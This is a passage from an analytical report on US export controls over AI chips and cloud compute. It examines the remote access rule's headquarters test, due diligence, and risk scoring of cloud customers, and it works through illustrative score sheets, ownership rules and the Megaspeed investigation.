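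That gap may soon matter. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond by training models at home and running them abroad. The rule is supposed to cover both training and running advanced models, but the work of running them is much easier to split up.

Customers can see from a published test exactly what to change. Renting 750 H100s is simple, but moving a headquarters is expensive, and setting up a Singapore subsidiary achieves nothing because the rule applies to the ultimate parent. But a company that moves its top holding company to Singapore may no longer meet the condition, even if its founders, engineers and main investors stay in China. Officials would then have to argue that the real headquarters is still in China, the kind of dispute that fixed conditions were supposed to avoid.

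### How due diligence brings judgment back

The license condition depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The duty to check customers is wider, because data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (companies that manufacture chips for others) must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

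The difference matters for companies with mixed owners. An AI company might have its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, while a fund in Shenzhen owns 30 percent of it and appoints two of its seven directors. On paper, the company doesn't meet the headquarters condition, but the data center still has to look for this kind of stake and decide what it means. The fund may be a passive investor, or it may control the company through an undisclosed agreement or expect to use the compute for one of its other companies.

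The provider could ask for more documents, refuse the customer, or record its reasons and go ahead. Two careful providers might choose differently, and an investigator could later say that the one that rented out the chips was aware of a high probability that the real customer was in Shenzhen. Providers may also be unable to trace owners through layers of holding companies, and even with perfect records, someone would have to decide when influence becomes control.

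The word "indirect" causes similar problems with resellers. If a reseller in Bangkok rents 2,000 B200s, the data center operator needs to know who the reseller's clients are and how much each one uses. The reseller may provide only a list and a promise that it is accurate. How far the operator should investigate beyond that depends on the reseller's reputation, its prices, whether its business makes sense, and other facts that resemble the inputs to a risk score.

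Case-by-case licensing adds discretion after the rule's almost mechanical conditions have been applied. Officials can weigh anything relevant to an application, so they can approve a harmless use by a Chinese hospital group and refuse a military contractor. But applicants have little basis for predicting the decision.

Once the facts are known, the fixed conditions determine which customers fall under the rule without any further judgment. Finding the facts and deciding on the license still require judgment. The fixed conditions help the large majority of customers, who have no tie to a D:5 country and need no license under the headquarters test. For a company like the one in Singapore with a Shenzhen investor, they seem to offer little improvement over a score.

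### Early reactions and commercial effects

American supporters of export controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule showed the US was serious about loopholes China had used for years. SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published a few days before the rule came out, was more wary. It favored some restrictions on China but warned that poorly designed ones harm American interests.

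The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, objects that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. She is probably right about size, since a data center with fewer than 334 B200s would be small. But the headquarters test does not cover a large data center that has no D:5 or Macau customers. The threshold heavily constrains Southeast Asia because, as she also notes, Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented computing power.

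Chip sellers seem to be much stricter than the rule, which sets a threshold of about 758 H100s. Citing CNBC, Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers have told neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) they will get no chips if any capacity goes to Chinese firms.

Sellers that refuse more customers than the law requires are a serious problem for the argument that fixed conditions are precise. A seller can't watch how a neocloud's customers grow after the chips arrive, and it has little to gain from a Chinese startup that rents 50 of them. Refusing all Chinese customers is cheaper than tracking which ones approach the limit. The law's precision then doesn't help small Chinese customers, whom the government chose not to restrict. This effect could be temporary if sellers become less cautious as they gain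 experience with the rule.

Banks have no duty under the rule, but in effect they now also check data centers' customers. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a canceled deal by the end of November. More lenders now want borrowers to prove that they hold US export licenses before drawing money to buy chips, and this puts part of a $48 billion lending boom under review, according to *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026).

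Hardware supply to the region has also slowed. Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that they can't ship servers already on order, and that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

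Two dollar figures from SemiAnalysis measure different things. Nanos and colleagues give a value of at least $11 billion for 2026, which comes from the trade statistics they use as evidence of smuggling and doesn't estimate what the rule has cost. AIAIAI.FYI attributes to SemiAnalysis a figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business "delayed or cancelled" since the rule. This figure does concern the rule's effects, but it doesn't separate cancelled contracts from delayed ones, which may still go ahead. Some of it may also overlap with the loans that Bloomberg counted.

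The headquarters test accounts for only part of this. The five-country list is probably the larger cause of the halted shipments to Southeast Asia, because it requires a license even to supply a data center with no Chinese customers. The headquarters test is a more likely cause of the delayed loans to ByteDance's and Alibaba's landlords, though those projects also need chips shipped to listed countries. Both requirements began on the same day, so the early figures can't show how much disruption a compute threshold with a headquarters condition would have caused by itself.

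The details could still change, because the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up compute as points companies should consider raising. Congress may go further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add control over remote access to the export-control statute. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want to put several export-control measures into the annual defense bill.

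## The case for scoring customers on many signals

The AI company in Singapore that is partly owned by a Shenzhen fund falls outside the headquarters test. Supporters of a risk score would weigh the fund's stake and board seats together with everything else the provider knows about the company. If the company also rented hundreds of advanced chips, and its customer-service chatbot looked to the provider like a training run, they would want enhanced checks, even though none of this breaks a rule.

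### The risk-based approach in banking

Banks already judge how likely each customer is to be laundering money or financing terrorism, and spend most of their effort on the riskiest. Regulators call this the risk-based approach. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) builds its international standard around it, and countries then write the standard into their own laws. FATF (2012), last amended in June 2026, accepts that countries can't all take identical measures because their legal and financial systems differ.

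Under the standard, banks should consider the type of customer, the countries involved, and the product or service and how the customer receives it. One sign of higher risk is a company whose ownership is far more complicated than its business requires. Banks should apply enhanced checks when the risk is higher and can use simpler ones when it is lower. The standard contains no weights or formula, so a bank may well rate a customer without using numbers.

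FATF publishes a list of countries with serious failings in their safeguards and, as Egan and Heim describe, calls on its members to apply enhanced checks to customers from those countries. In August 2023 the list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A bank must apply these checks even if a customer looks low-risk in other ways.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) adds more detail in its guidelines on risk factors for banks in the EU. PayTechLaw's *Revised EBA guidelines on money laundering and terrorist financing risk factors* notes that the list of factors is not exhaustive, so a bank should look for others, and that the assessment is ongoing and covers existing customers. The guidelines let each bank choose its own weights, within limits. No single factor should unduly influence the result, and the profit a customer brings should not affect its rating. The weights must make it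 possible for some customers to be rated high risk. Staff must also be able to override an automated score, and should record why they did so. Even within these limits, two banks could rate the same company differently.

Some banks have found it easier to turn away whole groups of customers. According to Vixio, a regulatory news service, the EBA told banks their risk policies should not lead to "blanket refusal" of entire categories. FATF (2025) revised the international standard to encourage proportionate and simplified checks, noting that about 1.4 billion people still have no bank account. A risk-based system evidently doesn't stop a cautious firm from refusing everyone who looks troublesome. The chip sellers that won't supply any data center with Chinese customers do much the same.

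### How to build a score

A provider first chooses its signals and decides how to grade each one. It then gives every signal a weight, multiplies each grade by its signal's weight and adds the results. The sheet below scores a cloud customer this way, with grades from 1 (little concern) to 5 (serious concern). The numbers are invented, and a real sheet would probably have more rows and finer grades.

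| Signal | Weight | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and state ties | 6 | No D:5 owners or directors | Minority D:5 stake or board seats | D:5 parent or state control |
| Compute volume | 5 | Under 100 chips | 100 to 1,000 chips | Over 1,000 chips |
| Workload pattern | 5 | Fits the stated purpose | Unclear | Contradicts the stated purpose |
| Location | 2 | Offices and log-ins outside D:5 | Some log-ins from D:5 | Based in D:5 |
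| Chip type | 2 | No export-controlled chips | Some | Mostly export-controlled chips |

The weights add up to 20, so scores run from 20 to 100. Suppose the Singapore company rents 700 of Nvidia's H100s, and all its staff log in from Singapore. It says it runs a chatbot, but its workload pattern points to training. With the rows in the order of the table, its score is:

(6 × 3) + (5 × 3) + (5 × 5) + (2 × 1) + (2 × 5) = 70

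The provider then divides the range of scores into bands. For example, 20 to 44 points might mean basic checks, 45 to 64 basic checks plus a written explanation from the customer, and 65 or more enhanced checks. The Singapore company gets enhanced checks. It would score 50 if its workload pattern fit its stated purpose, and 58 if the Shenzhen fund sold its stake and gave up its board seats, so neither problem alone would lead to enhanced checks.

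The other two kinds of rule would miss this company. Its 700 H100s total about 11.1 million TPP, just under the remote access rule's threshold. Without a parent in a D:5 country, that rule would not cover it at any size. The company is also far too small for the compute-only tiers that Egan and Heim had in mind.

Some facts are too important to average with others, so most scores need overrides, which are fixed legal conditions that apply whatever the total. They suit cases in which a government has already decided what should happen. For example, a provider would check its customers against sanctions lists before calculating a score, and a match would lead to a refusal or a license application. Without that check, a Chinese military laboratory that rented 50 uncontrolled chips and described its work honestly would score just 52 and would only have to write an explanation.

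The provider also has to recalculate the score when a customer's behavior changes. If the Singapore company had started with 80 H100s and a real chatbot, it would have scored 40 and gone through basic checks. Growing to 700 chips would have raised its score to 50. It would have reached 70 only when its workload began to look like training, perhaps a year after it opened the account. A check at sign-up would have found nothing unusual except the fund.

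The weights are the hardest part to justify. A bank with thousands of confirmed fraud cases can test which facts best predicted them. A cloud provider has very few confirmed cases of the kind governments worry about, so for now its weights would mostly be based on opinion.

### Adding and multiplying

Adding up a customer's grades lets a good one make up for a bad one. Multiplying them can prevent this, but only if worse grades are closer to zero, as when a provider rates its confidence in the customer from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) on five equally important signals.

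| Customer | Ratings | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 on all five | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Customer A has a perfect rating of 1 on four signals but only 0.1 on ownership, because nobody can find out who owns it. Customer B raises slight doubts on all five signals. Averaging the ratings makes A look a little safer than B, because its four perfect ratings make up for the bad one. Multiplying them makes A look much worse, because its product is only 0.1.

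Multiplying ratings turns many slight doubts into a low score. A customer rated 0.8 on each of ten signals scores about 0.11, almost as low as customer A. If a provider kept adding signals, nearly all its customers' scores would fall toward zero, and it would have to move its bands each time.

The effect reverses on a scale where high numbers are bad. Many risk assessments multiply how likely a harm is by how serious it would be, and a cloud provider might multiply its concern about who a customer is by how much the customer could do with its chips. On a scale of 1 to 5, a military laboratory with five old chips would get 5 × 1 = 5, while a startup that scores 3 on both would get 3 × 3 = 9. Adding would give both of them 6. Multiplying makes sense if the provider is worried about large-scale training, because five old chips can't do much. If the law forbids serving the laboratory at all,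 neither method works, and the provider needs a rule that overrides the score.

A plain sum also scores each signal separately. In the score sheet, control by a D:5 parent adds 24 points over a customer with no such ties, whether the customer is training a language model or storing hospital records. If an official is concerned about Chinese ownership mainly when the customer trains large models, the provider would have to multiply the ownership and workload grades or write an override for that combination. For most purposes, a sum with a few overrides is probably better, since staff can see where each point came from.

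### A high-risk profile for cloud customers

Egan and Heim list the factors that could go into a high-risk profile for compute customers. Providers would report to the government any customer who exceeds the compute threshold and matches the profile. Anyone can look up some of these factors, such as whether the customer is on the main US sanctions list or the Entity List, faces other restrictions on buying advanced AI chips, or comes from a country on FATF's high-risk list.

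The rest of the profile takes more judgment. To judge whether a customer has "strong links to a country of concern", a provider could check where the customer and its owners are based, what ties its board has, and whether its directors or senior managers are currently affiliated with research institutions there. Other possible signs are internet addresses in that country and large amounts of data going to or from it. The profile also includes funding from an unclear source and a request for significantly more compute than developers typically use for cutting-edge models.

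This list could be the basis for a score, but it has no grades, weights or bands. It doesn't show how a manager's visiting post at a Chinese university compares with an owner in Beijing, or how many weak ties amount to a strong link. A provider that reported every customer with one weak tie would send the government many reports about ordinary academics. If it instead waited until several ties appeared together, it would be scoring its customers, even if it didn't record any numbers.

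Egan and Heim also want providers to keep monitoring customers after the first check. They mention contracts that take a customer over the threshold, purchases beyond what the stated project should need, and usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model. Any of these could change the assessment, much as a bank changes its rating of a small shop that starts receiving large transfers from abroad.

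They expect the facts about identity to be easy to collect, because a company will already have prepared them for its bank. The customer's stated use of the chips is harder to verify, and the sheet above gives that check a quarter of the total weight.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department also called the checks in its proposed cloud rule "risk-based", but in a narrower sense. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), every US provider would need a written program for identifying its foreign customers, suited to the provider's size, services, methods of opening accounts, available identifying information and customer base. These factors mostly describe the provider's own business, so they would help it decide how carefully to verify identities in general, but not which customers deserved a closer look.

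Under the proposal, providers would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also identify beneficial owners, defined as individuals who have substantial control of the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. This information would have to give the provider a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Further verification would be required only if the ordinary methods failed or left the provider in doubt. A Chinese military contractor with its papers in order could therefore pass with fewer questions than a harmless Kenyan startup missing a registration document. The government would keep a separate power to restrict particular foreign customers or whole countries if it found that they were using American clouds for malicious cyber activity.

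An exemption in the same proposal came much closer to scoring. A provider could avoid the identification rules if the Commerce Secretary found that its program for deterring abuse was good enough. The provider would use its past incidents, known weaknesses and outside warnings to draw up a list of "red flags", meaning patterns or activities that suggest hacking or similar misuse. Suspicious identity documents, odd account activity and complaints from victims or the police could count. The provider would then choose a response, such as watching the account, calling the customer or closing the account, or decide that none was needed.

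Under AGORA's text, the provider chooses the flags and how to weight them. The Secretary would judge whether the program was "sufficiently robust" after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. A company designing a program would have had little idea what would satisfy them all. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the industry group i2Coalition, asked the department for clear guidance on the exemption.

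The group also wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models when deciding what to report to the government. Providers would then not have to inspect customers' work. But if a score relied on these certifications, customers could get a good score by lying.

The proposal has apparently not advanced since. A March 2025 copy of AGORA still listed it as not finalized, and a year later the letter in Issues in Science and Technology found no binding duty on providers to verify customers. The identity checks may still have a legal basis, since the Department of Commerce traced them to President Trump's order of January 2021. The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

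The same letter argues that the Remote Access Security Act needs an effective KYC regime to succeed. Someone would still have to design that regime. Large providers seem to publish little about how they pick customers for closer checks, so it is hard to tell how much they already score customers. Egan and Heim think that, to enforce their own terms of service, providers probably look for single customers posing as several. They also note that Microsoft has called for a KYC program.

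### "Rigorous" checks on chips sold to China

A rule already in force leaves some companies to design their own checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials used to presume they would refuse licenses to export these chips to China and Macau, but they now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. One condition is that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties, including military users and companies on the Entity List, from using the chips remotely.

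The word "rigorous" appears only in the explanation at the front of the rule. The binding text requires the exporter to obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to the bureau. It sets no factors, weights or minimum documents. The bureau estimated about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in all, or 17 minutes each, so it probably wasn't expecting a detailed scoring method. Officials can still reject an application if they find the procedures weak, but a buyer can't tell in advance what they will accept.

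The exporter must also list any intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. This fixed condition does little to distinguish between the customers of a cloud company in Shanghai, because most of them are presumably Chinese and nearly all would be on the list.

To find a military contractor among thousands of ordinary Chinese companies, the provider has to look at other signals, such as state ties, research partners or the work itself, which is a good argument for using several. But the company choosing and weighing the signals here is a Chinese provider, which earns money from these customers and answers to a government that may want its military to have the chips. The score is useful only to the extent that the provider is willing to find military contractors.

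### Adapting to a published line

Supporters of scoring also argue that people will adjust their behavior to stay under any threshold they know about. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their cash across several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim describe how regulators barely enforced the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led banks to report far more and customers to become more evasive. Congress later made structuring a crime. A cloud customer could similarly split a training run to stay below a compute threshold.

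Some of this adjustment is lawful. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s to stay under the remote access rule's threshold is obeying the rule, though a government might still want to know about the rental.

A score makes such planning harder because the evader has to change several facts at once, and some of them, such as who owns the company, are hard to change. Evasion can also leave traces. Suppose three new companies each rent 250 H100s from the same provider, open their accounts in the same week and pay with money from the same fund. None of them comes near a threshold, and each may have a headquarters that raises no concern. A score that counts shared payment sources and linked accounts could move all three into a higher band.

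Officials could also write a rule against that trick, but they would have to think of it first. A score can catch a combination of signals that nobody foresaw, as long as someone chose to record each signal. If the three companies each used a different provider, no provider would see the link. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to find such customers, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so.

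People can adapt to a score as well. The Singapore company scores 70 and needs to lose only six points to avoid enhanced checks. Cutting its compute to under 100 chips would do it, but would ruin the project. It would be easier to tell the provider truthfully that it is training a model. Its workload pattern would then fit its stated purpose, and its score would fall to 50. Because the grades are added together, a customer can choose whichever points are easiest to lose. The provider could prevent this by giving points for any large training run, but every honest AI developer would then score higher too.

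Keeping the weights secret would make the score harder to game, but customers who face more questions than their competitors would find it harder to learn why. Secrecy would help least against the most determined customers. A state-backed developer could open a dozen accounts with slightly different owners and workloads and see which ones the provider asks about, though a small smuggling ring probably couldn't afford to.

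A score's more lasting advantage may be that a provider can change it quickly. A company that discovers a new trick can decide on its own to add a signal, whereas the government has to amend a published rule. The January 2024 proposal was meant to make such changes routine by requiring providers to certify every year that they had updated their programs for new threats.

Quick revision doesn't help if the facts going into the score are wrong. Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on customers for much of the sensitive information, and were unsure whether the data would be enough for officials to judge the risk.

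## Whether providers can establish a customer's location and owners

Ownership and location account for 40 percent of the weight in the invented score sheet, and the remote access rule's headquarters test also depends on them. Neither method works if the provider has these facts wrong. Some customers will lie, but even an honest one can have five locations and several kinds of owner, so the provider must first decide which ones to look for.

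### What "location" can mean

Suppose a firm that trains AI models to read medical scans is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and lists an office in Singapore as its headquarters. Its invoices go to an accounts office in Hong Kong. Most of its engineers work in Hangzhou, in eastern China, but connect through a company network that makes them appear to be in Tokyo. The chips it rents are in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

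| Meaning of location | The imaging firm | Where a provider can look | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Cayman Islands | Company register | Where anyone works |
| Headquarters | Singapore | Contract and company filings | Where managers make decisions |
| Billing address | Hong Kong | Invoices and bank details | Who uses the chips |
| Log-ins | Tokyo | Internet addresses in access logs | Where users really are |
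| Chips | Johor | The data center's own records | Everything about the customer |

Nobody at the firm has lied. Of the five entries, only the Hong Kong billing address links the firm to a D:5 country, because US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. That address is probably the least important of the five.

Headquarters matters most legally, but it is also the hardest of these to establish. In a 2010 case about which courts could hear a lawsuit, the US Supreme Court placed a company's principal place of business where its top officers direct it. Export officials don't have to use the same test. If they did, and the imaging firm's chief executive ran it from Hangzhou and visited Singapore twice a year, its headquarters would be in China. A company register wouldn't show that, but the provider's sales team might find out by noticing who comes to meetings and from where.

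Providers can easily record where customers log in from, but these records are easy to misread. Many companies route their staff's traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) for ordinary security reasons, which makes log-ins appear to come from the VPN server's location. A Swiss researcher visiting Shanghai would show up as a Chinese log-in. Working hours don't help much either, because Hangzhou, Singapore and Johor all keep the same time.

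### What "ownership" can mean

A holding company in Singapore owns all of the imaging firm's shares. The founder, who lives in Singapore, owns 26 percent of the holding company. A software company in Hangzhou owns 30 percent, a chip designer in Shanghai 20 percent, a Chinese provincial government's investment fund 10 percent and the staff 14 percent. The software company has also lent the firm money, on terms that let it veto a new chief executive. Suppose the software company and the chip designer are both on the Entity List.

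| Meaning of ownership | Question | Answer for the imaging firm |
|---|---|---|
| Registered owner | Who is on the share register? | The Singapore holding company |
| 25 percent beneficial owner | Which people own at least a quarter? | The founder |
| 50 percent affiliate | Do listed companies together own at least half? | Yes (30 + 20 percent) |
| Ultimate parent | Which company is at the top of the chain? | Probably the Singapore holding company |
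| Control without shares | Who can direct the firm in some other way? | The Hangzhou company, through its loan |
| State investment | Does a government own any of it? | Yes, 10 percent |

Assuming the Hangzhou company's own shares are spread among thousands of investors, a provider looking for a 25 percent owner would find only the founder. Most definitions of a beneficial owner also include anyone with substantial control, so a careful provider might add the Hangzhou company's chief executive because of the loan, while a less careful one would list only the founder.

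The ultimate parent is uncertain because nobody owns a majority of the holding company. Someone who counts only shares would place the parent in Singapore, but someone who also counts the loan might place it in Hangzhou. The location matters because the remote access rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

A share register can show that a state has invested in a company, but it rarely shows whether officials direct that company. The provincial fund may only want a return on its money, while a company with no state-owned shares may do what officials ask.

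### Records a provider can check

Most providers would start with the customer's own documents, such as its incorporation certificate, share register and list of directors. They could compare these with a public company register, annual accounts, sanctions lists and commercial databases that trace chains of ownership.

Company registers usually record the legal owner of a share. That owner may be a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares in its own name for someone else. Registry staff often file what a company sends them without investigating it. If a parent company is privately held, there may be little public information about its owners.

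Cloud providers can't rely on the American or Singaporean register of beneficial owners to identify who owns a customer. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, would have required most small American companies to name their beneficial owners to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In March 2025 the network exempted every company formed in the US. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, and even they don't have to name American owners. Cloud providers would have gained little from the original law anyway, because it opened the register only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. Singapore also keeps a central register of the people who control companies, but only public agencies can search it.

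Lists of restricted companies are much easier to use, and compliance staff may rely on them too much. Kenyon (2026) writes in *For Compliance Teams* that most analysts run a simple list search, and that compliance teams sometimes assume a US-based counterparty protects them from regulatory risk.

Those lists reflect politics as well as risk. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the US government had held off listing more than 100 companies it had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China. A customer's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that officials have no concerns about it.

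### The 50 percent affiliates rule

A company on a list of names also has a reason to set up new companies that aren't on it. For years, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally distinct foreign subsidiaries, unless officials listed those too. The Commerce Department's affiliates rule, in the Federal Register (2025), extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies.

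The rule adds stakes together. In its own example, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent. Their total is 50 percent, so C faces the stricter of its two owners' restrictions. If C owns half of Company D, D faces them as well, even though the two listed companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25 percent:

(35% + 15%) × 50% = 25%

The imaging firm would also fall under the rule, because its two listed shareholders own exactly half of its parent. If the chip designer sold one share, the restriction would no longer apply automatically, but the department called a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership a red flag that requires more investigation. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine that owner's stake would have to resolve the question, find an exception or apply for a license. Exporters would be liable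 for mistakes even if they acted in good faith.

The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and lasted six weeks. The department then suspended all of the rule's changes for a year. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) would have restored them on November 10, 2026. Days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. For now, a provider that screens customers against the Entity List has no general legal duty to treat a listed company's subsidiary as listed.

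A stricter ownership rule, which doesn't depend on the Entity List, applies to advanced chips. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send them to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. The Biden administration moved part of this requirement into its worldwide AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the new rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

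The department's guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still needs a license to receive the chips. The license requirement covers every destination outside the US, but not sales within the US. Genuine data center operators can keep using and servicing chips they already have until further notice.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia, shows how little accurate company records may reveal about a customer. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that it was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International. Its parent, Swiftdata, is also a Singapore company. On those facts, a test for companies headquartered in China would not flag Megaspeed.

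The two governments have confirmed the outline of their investigations. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

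Singapore had started its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police found too little evidence that Huang had committed those offenses. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The government describes her as a former chief executive, chairwoman and "key controller." Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

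The more serious claims remain unproven. American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and some suspect Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. China calls the spying allegations groundless, and Reuters couldn't verify them. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). Even the Entity List entry of November 2026 cites only a "significant risk" of diversion, and *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the entry doesn't say any occurred.

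People outside the government could see several signals, at different times. A reporter who visited Megaspeed's office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity. In April 2026, Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, changed its registered address to a unit occupied by an interior design firm (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Many harmless companies register at an address where they have no staff, so this means little by itself, but it is more significant for the parent of a company that buys expensive AI servers.

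*The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records also connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. A provider might have found that link by tracing the company's earlier names and shareholders. It would then have had to decide how long an old investment should count, since a state fund that sold its shares years ago may have no remaining influence.

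Suppose a company like Megaspeed uses more than 1,000 controlled chips, has its offices and log-ins in Singapore, and shows a workload that fits its stated purpose. Its result on the invented score sheet then depends almost entirely on how the provider grades an owner it can't identify.

| How the provider grades ownership | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: accepts the Singapore parent | 48 | Written explanation |
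| 3: treats the real owner as uncertain | 60 | Written explanation |
| 5: treats the real owner as a serious concern | 72 | Enhanced checks |

A provider that only searched the Entity List would have found nothing on Megaspeed until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client or had sold to "obviously pass-through shell companies." Any such arrangement may have been less obvious at the time. Police who could question Huang in person still received a misleading account of her role, and a data center's compliance staff would have had much less information.

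### Speedmatrix and Malaysia's response

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, adds another party between the chips and their user. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) repeats that report and adds that Malaysian company filings name Megaspeed as Speedmatrix's parent. Unlike the ownership link, the work for Alibaba is still supported only by press reporting.

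Speedmatrix imports its own servers and installs them in rented data centers, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). A landlord could have learned in an afternoon that Speedmatrix's parent was a company in Singapore, but it had no comparable way to look up Speedmatrix's clients. Speedmatrix would know who its clients were, but it had a financial interest in keeping them.

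Financing can make it hard to tell whether a customer is renting chips or owns them. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed. A customer that finances a supplier doesn't necessarily control it. But if a Chinese company paid for servers, had first claim on them and used all their capacity, an official might reasonably ask whether it was only renting them. The provider could not answer that from a share register, but might be able to from a loan agreement, if it thought to ask for one.

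On paper, Speedmatrix would score much like Megaspeed, with 48 points for a Singapore parent. If the landlord learned that the chips served Alibaba, it could score Alibaba as the end user instead, and ownership alone would raise the total to 72. The remote access rule would also apply above its threshold, because it covers indirect access.

Malaysia's trade ministry denied having cleared Megaspeed, and said its visits to data centers used by Speedmatrix were routine monitoring. After the US listing, Malaysia's investment authority said it would advise all data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. The advice is clear about those seven but gives operators no method for identifying other companies like them.

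Governments can also disagree on where a company is. The US listed PT Megaspeed International, one of the seven names, under Malaysia. Malaysian officials have no record of it operating there, and Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

The list may leave out other parts of the group. Cheong and Liang found that Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 included seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, but the US listed only four companies outside Singapore. Unless some have closed or merged since, at least three subsidiaries are missing. The affiliates rule would have covered them automatically if Megaspeed owned at least half of each, but the rule was already suspended when the department listed Megaspeed.

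### Two Californian customers

CBS News reported that Nvidia also sold chips to two California companies with Chinese parents. Kenyon quotes CBS's finding that one of them, an Nvidia "preferred partner," belongs to a Chinese firm whose chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. The other changed its name after the US blacklisted its parent. CBS also found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

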